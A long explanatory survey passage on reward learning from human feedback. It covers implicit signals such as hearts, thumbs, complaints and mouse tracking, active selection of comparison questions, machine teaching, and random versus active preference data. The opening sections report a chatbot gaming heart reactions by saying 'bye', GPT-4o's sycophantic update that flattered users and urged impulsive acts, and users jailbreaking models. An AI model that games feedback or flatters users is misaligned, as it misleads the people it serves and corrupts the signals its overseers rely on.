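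The researchers then trained three versions of a chatbot with rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts, varying only the weight given to hearts, and assigned users to them at random. The version with the highest weight received 28 per cent more hearts than the version with none, or roughly 1.28 per 1,000 messages instead of 1. Its helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent. It also said "bye" in 2.8 per cent of its messages, up from 0.7 per cent, and sometimes kept saying it while the user was still talking. People tend to leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The chatbot had learned when people click, which is only loosely related to when they are satisfied. The heart model also lowered the scores of justified refusals and was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

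OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it routinely used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in training, and that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback in this update.

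OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and fresher data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift.

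The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of evidence. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reactions. It finished the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumb ratings, so it is uncertain how much they contributed to the problem. Still, the case shows a limit of the corrections above. If people sincerely enjoy flattery when they click, a reward based on a perfect estimate of how many were pleased will still favor flattery.

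### Do the words of a complaint help?

A complaint is more informative than a click because it often explains what to change. Praise was less useful. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users were congratulating the model after jailbreaking it, or talking it into breaking its safety rules. The researchers therefore concentrated on negative feedback.

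They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests whose original answers had drawn complaints. In one condition it saw only the request, and in another it also saw the old answer and the complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations per condition. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions written by people for testing, while WildBench has real requests that are about five times as long. These are the scores after training on WildChat:

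| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests, answered afresh | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Criticised answers, replaced afresh | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Criticised answers, rewritten using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

The complaints helped on the short questions and hurt on the long ones. With LMSYS data, they helped Vicuna slightly on MT-Bench, made no difference to Mistral on that benchmark, and again hurt both models on WildBench. Most of Mistral's improvement came from copying a stronger model, which required no feedback.

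Liu and colleagues suggest that users already state what they want in WildBench requests, so a model trained to guess at unstated wishes follows those requests less closely. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives an example of how this could happen. Someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The vegan version is a better answer for that person, but a model trained to give it immediately would give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. In the same paper, a language model sorted real complaints and classified only 48 per cent as ones that should apply to all users who ask the same question.

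Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept that 48 per cent and argue that the feedback is better than earlier tests suggested. They asked models to revise 1,000 real answers with and without the user's complaint. A large model fixed the problem in 89 per cent of cases with the complaint and 70 per cent without it, while a small model fixed it in 53 and 26 per cent. But a language model acting as judge often failed to prefer the better revision. In cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, the judge chose that revision just 34 per cent of the time for the large model and 54 per cent for the small one. It often missed errors that the large model couldn't find without the complaint, and it tended to favour changes of style.

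In a cleaner test, the researchers took 500 good answers and planted four kinds of error in each, one at a time, so they knew what needed fixing in all 2,000 versions. On a subset of these, they also varied how much the simulated user revealed:

| Simulated user's message | Extra errors fixed, large model | Extra errors fixed, small model |
|---|---|---|
| How to fix the error | 9 points | 32 points |
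| What the error is | 6 points | 17 points |
| Only that something is wrong | 3 points | 10 points |

Bare disapproval is thus worth something, but a full correction was worth about three times as much.

This reply to Liu and colleagues is only partly convincing. The success rates on real conversations measure whether the revision did what the user asked, which favours revisions made with access to the request. Human ratings agreed only weakly with these automatic ones. The study also tested revisions within a conversation and trained no models, so it doesn't account for the poor WildBench scores. A complaint can clearly help repair the answer it refers to, but it is harder to use it to improve answers for other people.

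*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses complaints differently, to build pairs of rejected and preferred answers. It starts from about 89,000 WildChat conversations. GPT-4 had detected dissatisfaction in 12 per cent of them and satisfaction in 5 per cent. The answer that displeased the user becomes the rejected one. In each round, the model in training reads the complaint and writes a new answer, which is treated as the preferred one without any check that it is better.

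Two rounds of DRIFT training raised the WildBench score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 48.7 to 51.7, and that of a 14-billion-parameter model from 55.1 to 58.3. A rival method, which generated both answers in each pair itself, left both models below their starting scores. But DRIFT did nearly as well when the model wrote its new answers without seeing the user's complaint, so the complaint's wording contributed little. DRIFT also produced similar gains on a dataset that used GPT-4's ratings instead of users' reactions. The results support training against known bad answers, but they are weak evidence that real users' dissatisfaction is a better guide than an automatic rating.

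### Reading the cursor and the eyes

Users who never complain about a model's answers still leave traces, such as mouse movements. For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,336 question-and-answer sessions with 59 paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers chose a topic, asked at least three questions, and either scored one model's answers or compared two models side by side. Ten times a second, software logged the mouse position and estimated from a webcam where the person was looking.

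In 695 side-by-side sessions, the researchers tried to predict which answer the person had preferred. Models given only the text were correct about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 64 per cent using measurements such as how long someone spent on each answer and how far down they read. Its accuracy fell to 63 per cent without the gaze data and to 61 per cent without the mouse data. The mouse data helped most with long answers, because people have to move the mouse to scroll through them.

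The 64 per cent accuracy is probably a little too high, because the researchers picked the 50 most useful measurements using all of the data, including the sessions they later used for testing. With every measurement included, accuracy was 61 per cent.

They also used the predictions to train eight small language models, whose answers GPT-4.1-mini scored out of ten. Predictions from text alone raised the average score by 0.12, those that also used mouse data by 0.35, and those that used both mouse and gaze data by 0.19. Training on the workers' stated choices raised it by only 0.11. The predictions came with confidence levels that the training could use and the stated choices did not, so these results don't show that mouse movements are a better guide to preferences than stated choices are. Predictions from mouse and gaze also did better than those from text in a check with human raters,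 but it covered 30 requests to one model, and the raters agreed with each other only weakly.

The workers still had to state their preferences explicitly so that the random forest could learn what their cursor movements meant. They were also reading in order to judge, and people may move the mouse differently when they just want an answer.

### What do users agree to?

Traces save a great deal of labelling, but all of these projects also used feedback that people were asked to give. Meta could assemble a million examples from ordinary traffic without paying anyone to compare answers. It still needed annotators' judgements for the separate helpfulness and safety rewards that kept heart reactions from dominating training. GPT-4 spotted dissatisfaction in the DRIFT data using rules derived from conversations that people had rated.

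How much privacy users lose depends on what the company stores with each trace. Each of Meta's training examples included up to ten previous turns of the conversation. Hearts were especially common in chats about emotional bonding, recommendations and personal writing, so some of the more intimate conversations were more likely to supply positive examples. The 900,000 examples without a heart came from messages where users hadn't pressed anything. Liu and colleagues warn that training on such dialogues can leak private information.

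The researchers who recorded mouse and eye movements obtained consent, stored no video and removed the workers' identities before releasing the data. They worry that their results will encourage companies to track people without asking. That worry seems justified, particularly for mouse movements, which a website can log without a camera or any visible sign. A typed complaint is a better source of feedback because it contains more information about what to change, and the user at least knows that they have sent it, even if they don't expect it to end up in a training set.

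Asking users for permission also changes whose traces are collected. WildChat's users accepted logging in exchange for free access to a model, and people with confidential work or embarrassing questions had good reason to go elsewhere. Correcting for unequal click rates can't recover the preferences of those who did, because their conversations are missing as well as their clicks.

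## How does a system choose which comparisons and rankings to ask for?

A chatbot company that relies on users' reactions learns only about the answers people happened to react to. A system that asks questions can instead score many possible questions by how much it expects the answers to change its belief about the reward, then ask the one with the highest score. The scoring method matters a great deal, because one popular early method gave the highest scores to questions whose options were identical, even though the answers would reveal nothing about the reward.

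### From a belief to a question

Most of these systems repeat the same steps:

1. Start with a belief over the reward weights, sometimes based on a demonstration.
2. Generate candidate questions, each made up of two or more trajectories.
3. Score each candidate by how useful its answer should be.
4. Show the teacher the best one and record the answer.
5. Update the belief by Bayes' rule and return to step 2, until no remaining question seems worth the teacher's time.

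The belief rarely has a simple formula, so the system stores it as a sample of possible weights. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) uses 1,000 sets of weights. The Metropolis algorithm draws the sample by moving from one set of weights to another. It always accepts a move to more probable weights and only sometimes accepts a move to less probable ones, so it visits each region roughly in proportion to the region's probability under the belief.

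There are two main ways to generate candidates. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) constructs each pair of trajectories from scratch by searching over all the movements the robot could make. This search can be slow. In one simulated task for Fetch, a mobile robot with a seven-jointed arm, each trajectory has 19 steps with seven control values per step, so describing a pair takes 266 numbers, plus the starting position.

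The other way is to prepare a large pool of questions and choose from it. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) generated 500,000 pairs by applying random controls and calculated their features once, in advance. The system can then only ask about behaviour in the pool, and random controls don't always produce much worth asking about. For a simulated robot that tosses a capsule towards baskets, Bıyık found that most random throws were uninteresting, and used a sampling method that spreads the candidates more evenly.

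### How the system expects people to answer

To score a question, the system has to predict how a teacher with each possible reward would answer it. For a comparison, the exponential choice model simplifies to

$$P(\xi_1 \text{ over } \xi_2 \mid w) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta\,[R(\xi_1) - R(\xi_2)]\right)}$$

The probability that a teacher picks one trajectory over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. When β is 1, the teacher picks the better trajectory 88 per cent of the time if its reward is two points higher, and 73 per cent of the time if it is one point higher. If the rewards are equal, the teacher picks each trajectory half the time.

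For a ranking, the model multiplies together a series of choices, each from the options that are left:

$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2 \succ \dots \succ \xi_K \mid w) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{\exp[\beta R(\xi_k)]}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} \exp[\beta R(\xi_j)]}$$

In the coffee example, a teacher with reward A, who wants to protect the laptop, puts the detour first with probability 67 per cent, and then puts the middle route ahead of the straight one with probability 73 per cent. Even this teacher therefore gives the full correct ranking only 49 per cent of the time.

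To model an "about equal" button, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues use a number δ, the smallest difference in reward that people can reliably notice. With β at 1,

$$P(\xi_1 \mid w) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp[\delta + R(\xi_2) - R(\xi_1)]}$$

$$P(\text{equal} \mid w) = (e^{2\delta} - 1)\, P(\xi_1 \mid w)\, P(\xi_2 \mid w)$$

and the formula for ξ₂ is the same as for ξ₁ with the two trajectories swapped. If δ is 0, nobody ever answers "about equal" and the ordinary comparison model returns.

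Suppose δ is 1. When two trajectories have the same reward, the teacher calls them "about equal" 46 per cent of the time. When one is two points better, the teacher picks it 73 per cent of the time, answers "about equal" 22 per cent of the time, and picks the worse one 5 per cent of the time. Without the "about equal" option, the teacher would pick the worse one 12 per cent of the time.

The extra answer consistently reduced mistakes in simulations with 100 randomly generated reward functions. It was also informative, since two options that look about equal must have similar rewards. Discarding these answers slowed learning in three of the four tasks and hardly changed it in the other. Offering the extra answer still helped when simulated teachers had different values of δ that the system didn't know.

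### The most an answer can tell

An answer can't carry more information than the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers. This sets a ceiling for each kind of question:

| Question | Possible answers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two | 2 | 1 bit |
| Better of two, or about equal | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| Best of four | 4 | 2 bits |
| Full ranking of four | 24 | 4.6 bits |

A question provides the most information possible only if the system considers every answer equally likely and the teacher's reward fully determines their answer. Real questions usually provide much less.

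### Volume removal

If teachers never made mistakes, each answer would rule out every set of weights that favours the trajectory the teacher rejected. The best comparison would rule out half of the remaining sets, so ten such answers would leave less than a thousandth of the original sets.

Because teachers make mistakes, an answer can't completely rule out any reward. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) explains that the system instead updates a belief over the possible rewards, so it needs another measure of how much has changed. Sadigh and colleagues used volume removal. The system multiplies the probability of each reward by the probability that a teacher with that reward would give the answer, then adds up the products. The volume removed is one minus this sum.

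Suppose the coffee robot assigns rewards A and B a probability of 0.5 each and asks the teacher to choose between the detour and the straight route. The teacher picks the detour. Reward A keeps 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44 of the volume and reward B keeps 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06. The total is 0.50, so the answer removes half the volume.

The robot has to score the question before it hears the answer. Let p̄(q) be the probability of answer q, averaged over the belief. Answer q would remove a volume of 1 − p̄(q), and it arrives with probability p̄(q). The expected volume removed is therefore

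$$V(Q) = \sum_q \bar p(q)\,[1 - \bar p(q)] = 1 - \sum_q \bar p(q)^2$$

Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, use a slightly different version, which maximises the smaller of the volumes that the two possible answers would remove. For a comparison, both versions score questions highest when the system considers the two answers equally likely.

### Why two identical options get the top score

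A system might consider both answers to a comparison equally likely because it doesn't yet know the teacher's reward, even though that reward determines the answer, or because the teacher has no reason to prefer either option. Volume removal treats these cases alike.

Identical options are the extreme case. Whatever the teacher's reward, the teacher picks each of K identical options with probability 1/K, so the score is 1 − 1/K, the highest possible for K options. For a pair, that is 0.5. If the coffee robot shows the detour twice, either answer lowers the probabilities of rewards A and B from 0.5 to 0.25 each. This removes half the volume, but when the robot rescales the belief, both probabilities return to 0.5.

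Bıyık, Palan and colleagues proved that identical options maximise the score. The printed proof squares each reward's answer probability before averaging over the belief, when it should average first and then square. The conclusion about identical options holds either way, but the printed version would score other questions wrongly. For example, the choice between the detour and the straight route would score 0.21, when it should also score 0.5.

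Volume removal still often works in practice. According to Bıyık, this is because the search for a question usually stops at a local optimum, a pair that scores better than similar pairs but isn't the best overall. Such a pair can be informative even though the highest-scoring question is useless.

An "about equal" button prevents identical options from always winning, but volume removal can still score a less informative question above a more informative one. With δ at 1, it scores the identical routes at 0.64 and the detour against the straight route at 0.65, but it gives the detour against the middle route 0.66, although that question is much less informative.

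### Information gain

Information gain, which Bajgar and colleagues used to choose demonstrations, avoids this problem. Its formula uses entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits:

$$I(w; q) = H(w) - \mathbb{E}_q[H(w \mid q)] = H(q) - \mathbb{E}_w[H(q \mid w)]$$

The middle expression is the system's current uncertainty about the weights, minus its average uncertainty after the answer. The one on the right is its uncertainty about the answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the teacher's weights, which comes from the teacher's own inconsistency. The two are equal because, on average, learning the answer reduces uncertainty about the weights by as much as learning the weights would reduce uncertainty about the answer.

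A high score therefore requires a question whose answer the system can't predict but the teacher can give confidently. The table compares three questions about the coffee routes, with even odds on A and B and β at 1:

| Question | System's uncertainty | Teacher's uncertainty | Information gain | Volume removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour or straight | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.5 |
| Detour or middle | 1 bit | 0.84 bits | 0.16 bits | 0.5 |
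| Detour or detour | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.5 |

Volume removal can't distinguish between these questions, but information gain ranks them sensibly. The detour and the straight route differ by two points under either reward, so the teacher will usually choose the one they prefer. The detour and the middle route differ by only one point, so the teacher will make mistakes more often.

Offering more options doesn't necessarily yield more information. Asking a person to pick the best of all three routes yields only about 0.36 bits, the same as a demonstration chosen from those routes. Asking them to rank all three would yield 0.52 bits, as would offering just the detour and the straight route with an "about equal" button.

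The best question also depends on how reliable the teacher is. If β is 3, comparing the detour with the middle route would give 0.72 bits, because a careful teacher can reliably notice a difference of one point, and comparing the detour with the straight route would give 0.98 bits. A robot that overestimates β will therefore ask about differences too small for the teacher to judge.

The idea is older than its use in robotics. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, explain why the expression on the right is much easier to calculate. It requires only the system's current belief, while using the middle expression on 500,000 comparisons would require calculating a million updated beliefs, one for each possible answer to each comparison.

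Houlsby and colleagues also explain that a system can ignore the teacher's uncertainty without harm if every question is equally noisy, because the same amount would be subtracted from every score. If some questions are noisier than others, the system can get stuck on borderline cases, much as the rule for choosing demonstrations got stuck on the jail square.

With a sample of M possible weights, w₁ to w_M, the robot can estimate the information gain as

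$$I \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{q} \sum_{m=1}^{M} P(q \mid w_m)\, \log_2 \frac{P(q \mid w_m)}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{n=1}^{M} P(q \mid w_n)}$$

The fraction compares the probability of an answer under one set of weights with its average probability under all of them. If each answer has the same probability under every set of weights, the fraction is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and the question scores 0. This score takes about as long to compute as volume removal, so using volume removal, the worse score, saves no time.

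### What people made of the questions

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues compared the two methods in simulations and with people. In the simulations, the robot learned the reward faster with information gain in all four tasks, with or without the "about equal" button. Information gain also led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on. As in the simulations described earlier, the simulated teachers followed the choice model that the robot assumed.

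In the user study's simulated tasks, 15 people compared ways of driving a car near another vehicle and ways of tossing a capsule towards baskets. Another 12 compared movements of a real Fetch robot. For each task, participants answered 30 questions in random order, 15 chosen by each method, without knowing which method had chosen which.

| Measure | Driving | Tossing | Fetch robot |
|---|---|---|---|
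| Questions easier to answer | Information gain | Information gain | Information gain |
| Fewer pairs people couldn't tell apart | Information gain | Information gain | No significant difference |
| Preferred final behaviour | Information gain | Information gain | Not tested |

The first row shows participants' ratings on a seven-point scale after every question, and all the differences credited to information gain were statistically significant. For the last row, participants saw one trajectory based on each learned reward and rated which matched their preferences better. The researchers left Fetch out of this test because computing the best trajectories would have taken too long.

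The ease ratings support the idea that questions are easier to answer when the options differ clearly in reward. The final preferences matter more, because the robot could still learn little from an easy question. But each participant judged only one pair of final trajectories per task, and the groups were small. The researchers had also asked everyone to rank the features beforehand to keep their answers consistent. People who are less sure of what they want might find both kinds of question harder.

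Another limitation of the model is that it treats a comparison as hard only when the two rewards are close. A long clip may be hard to remember, and a pair that differs in several ways may be confusing even if one option is clearly better overall. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues tried adding a term to the score that favours pairs differing mainly in one feature, since people may find these easier to interpret.

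### Other rewards and other scores

The reward model also limits which questions the system asks. Bıyık describes a robot learning a version of mini-golf with eight targets, each worth a different amount to the player. If the reward is a weighted sum of the shot's speed and angle, the best shot is always near an extreme, such as the fastest shot at the widest angle. A robot using this model asked only about shots near the limits of its range, including some that missed the target area.

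*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) replaces the weighted sum with a Gaussian process. This model assumes that similar trajectories earn similar rewards, and it estimates the uncertainty in each trajectory's reward. It can assign a high reward to a target in the middle of the range, so the robot can ask about shots aimed there. The robot still chooses questions by information gain, but the calculation is harder because the reward no longer depends on a short list of weights.

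Systems that learn the reward with neural networks can compare the predictions of several copies of the network, as Mehta and Losey's system did. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) either does this or randomly switches off parts of one network to get varied predictions. It then scores pairs of clips from existing recordings by information gain or by how much the predictions disagree.

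*APReL* (2021), a software library for this kind of learning, also includes a score based on regret. This suits a robot that needs to act well but doesn't need to learn the exact reward. The robot favours questions about pairs of trajectories where each is best under one possible reward but performs poorly under the other.

### The cost of thinking one question ahead

All of these scores measure the value of one question at a time. Ideally, the robot would plan a whole sequence of questions, including how to follow up each possible answer, but this is too hard to compute for any sizeable problem. Robots therefore use a greedy method, asking the question that scores best now and choosing again after the answer. A greedy robot may pass over a question that has little value by itself but would make the next answer much more useful.

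A robot that chooses questions greedily by volume removal needs at most about 2.3 times as many questions as the best possible strategy to remove at least 90 per cent of the volume that strategy would remove. But a robot could satisfy this guarantee by asking only about identical options and learning nothing. The guarantee applies to the volume before rescaling, so meeting it is little evidence of how well the robot learns, as Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge in their paper on DemPref.

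Bıyık, Palan and colleagues claimed a similar guarantee for information gain in 2019. The DemPref paper says that no such guarantee holds, because the proof would require that a question never becomes more informative as answers come in. The coffee example shows how this requirement can fail. Once the robot's belief in reward A has reached 0.88, asking it to compare the detour and the straight route again is worth only 0.21 bits. If the teacher unexpectedly picks the straight route, the belief returns to 0.50 and the same question is again worth 0.47 bits. The greedy method can still work well, as it did in the simulations, but this proof gives no reliable limit on how far it might fall short.

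### Asking several questions at once

Choosing questions one at a time can also keep people waiting. In one study of DemPref, which used volume removal, each question took about 45 seconds to generate, or around 11 minutes for 15 questions. Several participants complained about the delay.

A system can reduce waiting by choosing a batch of questions together and updating its belief only after it has all the answers. Several people can then answer at the same time, if they want roughly the same behaviour. But the system cannot use the answer to one question to choose another in the same batch, so it usually needs to ask more questions in total.

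Taking the ten highest-scoring questions tends to produce ten versions of the same question. If the coffee robot asks twice about the detour and the straight route, the two answers together provide 0.69 bits, not 0.95, because the second partly repeats the first. In a larger task, the robot would do better to replace one of those questions with one about something else, such as how close the cup may come to a bystander.

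Finding the best possible batch isn't practical because there are about 22 quadrillion ways to choose ten questions, even after narrowing the pool to 200. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh therefore test several shortcuts. One sorts the 200 questions into ten groups of similar ones and takes the most central question from each. Another, called successive elimination, repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and drops the one with the lower information gain until ten remain.

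The method they found most effective uses a determinantal point process, a mathematical tool for selecting varied sets. For a batch of two questions with information gains g₁ and g₂, it gives the pair a score of

$$g_1^2\, g_2^2\, (1 - s^2)$$

where s measures how similar the questions are, from almost 0 for very different questions to 1 for identical ones. Two questions worth 0.47 bits each with a similarity of 0.9 score 0.009. If a question worth only 0.30 bits replaces one of them and the similarity falls to 0.1, the score rises to 0.020. The system therefore accepts a weaker question because it covers something new. For larger batches, it adds questions one by one, each time choosing the one that raises the score of the whole set most.

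Bıyık and Sadigh's earlier guarantee for batches is much weaker than the one for single questions. For batches of ten, it allows ten times as many questions, because the proof assumes that only the best question in each batch removes any volume. Batches do much better in practice. When Bıyık measured progress by elapsed time, successive elimination clearly outperformed choosing questions one at a time, because the robot spent less time calculating between answers.

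## When does choosing the questions beat random questions or a good teacher?

Choosing questions takes computing time, so it is worthwhile only if the system learns more from the answers than it would from random questions or from examples a good teacher would choose. The possible gain depends largely on what the system has to learn.

Suppose the coffee robot's owner objects when the cup passes too close to the laptop. The smallest acceptable distance is somewhere between 0 and 100 centimetres, and the robot has to find it to within one centimetre. Each example is a delivery at some distance, and the owner labels it acceptable or too close.

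With deliveries at random distances, the robot needs on the order of 100 examples, because few of them land near the limit and the rest teach it almost nothing. With binary search, it needs about seven. It asks about 50 centimetres, then 25 or 75 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range until less than one centimetre is left. An owner who knows the limit can teach it with two examples, one delivery that is barely acceptable and one that is barely too close. Dasgupta had used this kind of problem to compare random examples with binary search, and *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2011) added the teacher. To find the limit to within a millimetre, the robot would need about 1,000 random examples or ten questions, but still only two examples from the teacher.

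Binary search depends on correct answers. If the owner gets each answer wrong 10 per cent of the time, all seven will be right only 48 per cent of the time. A mistake on the first question sends the robot to the wrong half of the range, while a mistake on the last leaves it off by about a centimetre.

Dasgupta's second example shows that choosing questions may not help at all. The data points lie on a circle, and a straight line separates the acceptable ones from the rest. Suppose the robot can approach a round table from any direction, and the owner dislikes one narrow range of directions that covers 1 per cent of the circle. If the robot divides the circle into 100 slices, each direction the owner accepts rules out only one slice. The robot has to try about 50 slices for an even chance of finding the bad one, whatever order it tries them in.

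If the owner disliked half of all directions, a few random questions would find a good direction and a bad one, and binary search could then find both edges of the bad range. So choosing questions helps most when each answer can split the remaining possibilities fairly evenly, and least when the robot is looking for a rare exception.

A teacher who dislikes one slice can reveal it with a single example, but a teacher who dislikes none must give an accepted example from every slice to prove that none of them is bad.

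### The fewest examples that can teach a rule

Goldman and Kearns (1995) studied the teaching dimension of a set of possible rules, which is the smallest number of examples that is always enough for a learner to identify the right rule when a teacher picks them. The teacher knows the rule, and the learner only has to discard every rule the examples contradict.

No active learner can guarantee to identify the rule with fewer examples than the best teacher needs. Suppose a learner can always find the right rule with ten questions. A teacher who knows the rule could present the same ten examples with their answers, and may be able to leave out those the learner needed only to choose its later questions.

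Cakmak and Thomaz give figures for conjunctions, rules that require certain features to have certain values. Their objects have six features with two possible values each.

| Who chooses the examples | Examples needed | What the learner achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random) | 96 | At most 10% error, with 95% probability |
| The learner | 10 to 64 | The exact rule |
| The best possible teacher | At most 7 | The exact rule |

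The random figure comes from a standard guarantee for any learner that picks a rule consistent with its examples:

$$m \geq \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(n \ln 3 + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Here m is the number of examples, n the number of features, ε the error allowed and δ the accepted chance of exceeding it. With n = 6, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 96 examples. This figure is for approximate learning and the other two are for exact learning, so the three aren't directly comparable. It is also cautious, since only 64 different objects exist and 96 random examples must include repeats.

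The number of questions the learner needs depends on luck and on the rule. A rule can require each of the six features to have one value, require it to have the other, or leave it free, which gives 3⁶ = 729 possible rules. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve that number, so the learner needs at least ten questions. But if the rule fixes all six features, only one of the 64 objects fits it, and the learner may have to ask about nearly all of them to find it.

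The best teacher needs min(r + 2, n + 1) examples, where r is the number of features that matter. One of the rules in the experiments was HOUSE, an object with a pink triangle on top and a square underneath. Three features matter, so five examples are enough:

| Example | A house? | Rules still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Any house | Yes | 64 |
| A house with all three irrelevant features changed | Yes | 8 |
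| A house with the top's shape changed | No | 4 |
| A house with the top's colour changed | No | 2 |
| A house with the bottom's shape changed | No | 1 |

The teacher's main advantage is in the second example, which shows at once that three features don't matter. A learner can't safely change three features together, because a "no" wouldn't reveal which of them mattered. The first example also helps a lot by cutting the possible rules from 729 to 64. A learner that starts from it can change one feature at a time and finish in six questions.

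### How well do people teach?

Cakmak and Thomaz had people teach such rules to a virtual agent in two experiments, with ten people in each of four conditions. They scored each example by how much it improved the agent's accuracy compared with the best example available at that moment, from 0 for a redundant example to 1 for a perfect one.

People who received no advice taught much better than random selection would have, but not optimally. Most of them began with a positive example. Another group received the best strategy in everyday language and taught significantly better, mainly because they changed the irrelevant features together. They were worse at the later steps, where most lost track of which features they had already changed and either stopped too early or tested the agent until they found something it was unsure about.

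In the second experiment, the agent could ask questions when the teacher pressed an "Any questions?" button. People who used the button as they liked did not teach optimally. The other group gave the first two examples from the best strategy and then let the agent ask. Everyone in that group taught the complete rule with the fewest possible examples or close to it, and their examples scored significantly higher than those in the other three conditions.

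These teachers had an easier job than most people who teach a robot, because the researchers told them the exact rule. The coffee robot's owner may not know the limit in centimetres and may recognise "too close" only when they see it. That owner couldn't pick the two ideal deliveries but could still answer the seven questions.

For many tasks, nobody can write down the best teaching strategy. Cakmak and Thomaz simulated a teacher for a program that sorts emails from two newsgroups. The teacher always picked the email that would most improve the program's accuracy on the rest, and the program learned faster than when it asked about the emails it was least sure how to classify. A person couldn't teach this way, because it requires testing every email in advance, but the result shows that there are better sets of examples than the ones active learning finds.

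### The best teacher for a reward function

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* applies the same idea to reward weights. It assumes a teacher who knows the true weights and never makes a mistake. On a small grid with five pieces of feedback, demonstrations ruled out the largest share of the wrong weights, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops. With 15 to 20 pieces, comparisons did about as well as demonstrations.

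With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out the most reward functions because they can rank every trajectory, including poor ones that a demonstration doesn't rank against each other. Ranking the poor trajectories often makes no difference in the environment where the robot learned, but it can matter in a new environment where the best trajectories are no longer possible.

The teacher in the main experiment first picked the environments that together could rule out the most weights, then picked feedback within them. The researchers generated 50 layouts in each of two simulated worlds and held back ten for testing. The learned rewards led to zero or almost zero regret on those ten with every type of feedback. A teacher who gave the same amount of feedback at random did worse. In a world with lava, random comparisons were even less useful than random stops, because two random trajectories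 rarely differed in whether they touched the lava. As with the bad slice of the circle, the informative cases were too rare to find by chance.

The study shows that careful teaching beats careless teaching, but it didn't compare careful teaching with active learning, where the learner chooses its own questions. The advantage of careful teaching would probably be smaller with real people, who make mistakes and can't list their own weights.

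### Random questions for language models

In language models, the usual rival to active selection is random selection. The most direct negative result comes from Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They used direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Training makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the model. The reward that the model implicitly gives to answer y for prompt x is

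$$r(x, y) = b \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where π is the probability under the model in training, π_ref the probability under the frozen copy, and b a constant. If training has doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of another, their rewards differ by b log 4.

During training, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, and an AI judge labelled selected pairs. Random selection picked pairs with equal probability. Active selection first kept the prompts for which the model's answers were least predictable, then chose the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, which are those where the model already strongly favoured one answer.

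Oh and colleagues tested four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. Each dataset had 10,000 examples, and each run had 625 training steps. The researchers repeated each setting three times. The judges were three reward models of varying quality and three versions of GPT-5. The same judge labelled the pairs and measured the trained model's win rate against the model before DPO.

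The results with GPT-5 judges, the strongest ones, were as follows:

| Task | Judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-5 mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5 mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| Instructions | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| Instructions | GPT-5 mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% | 51.6% |
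| Instructions | GPT-5 nano | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.4% | 49.1% |

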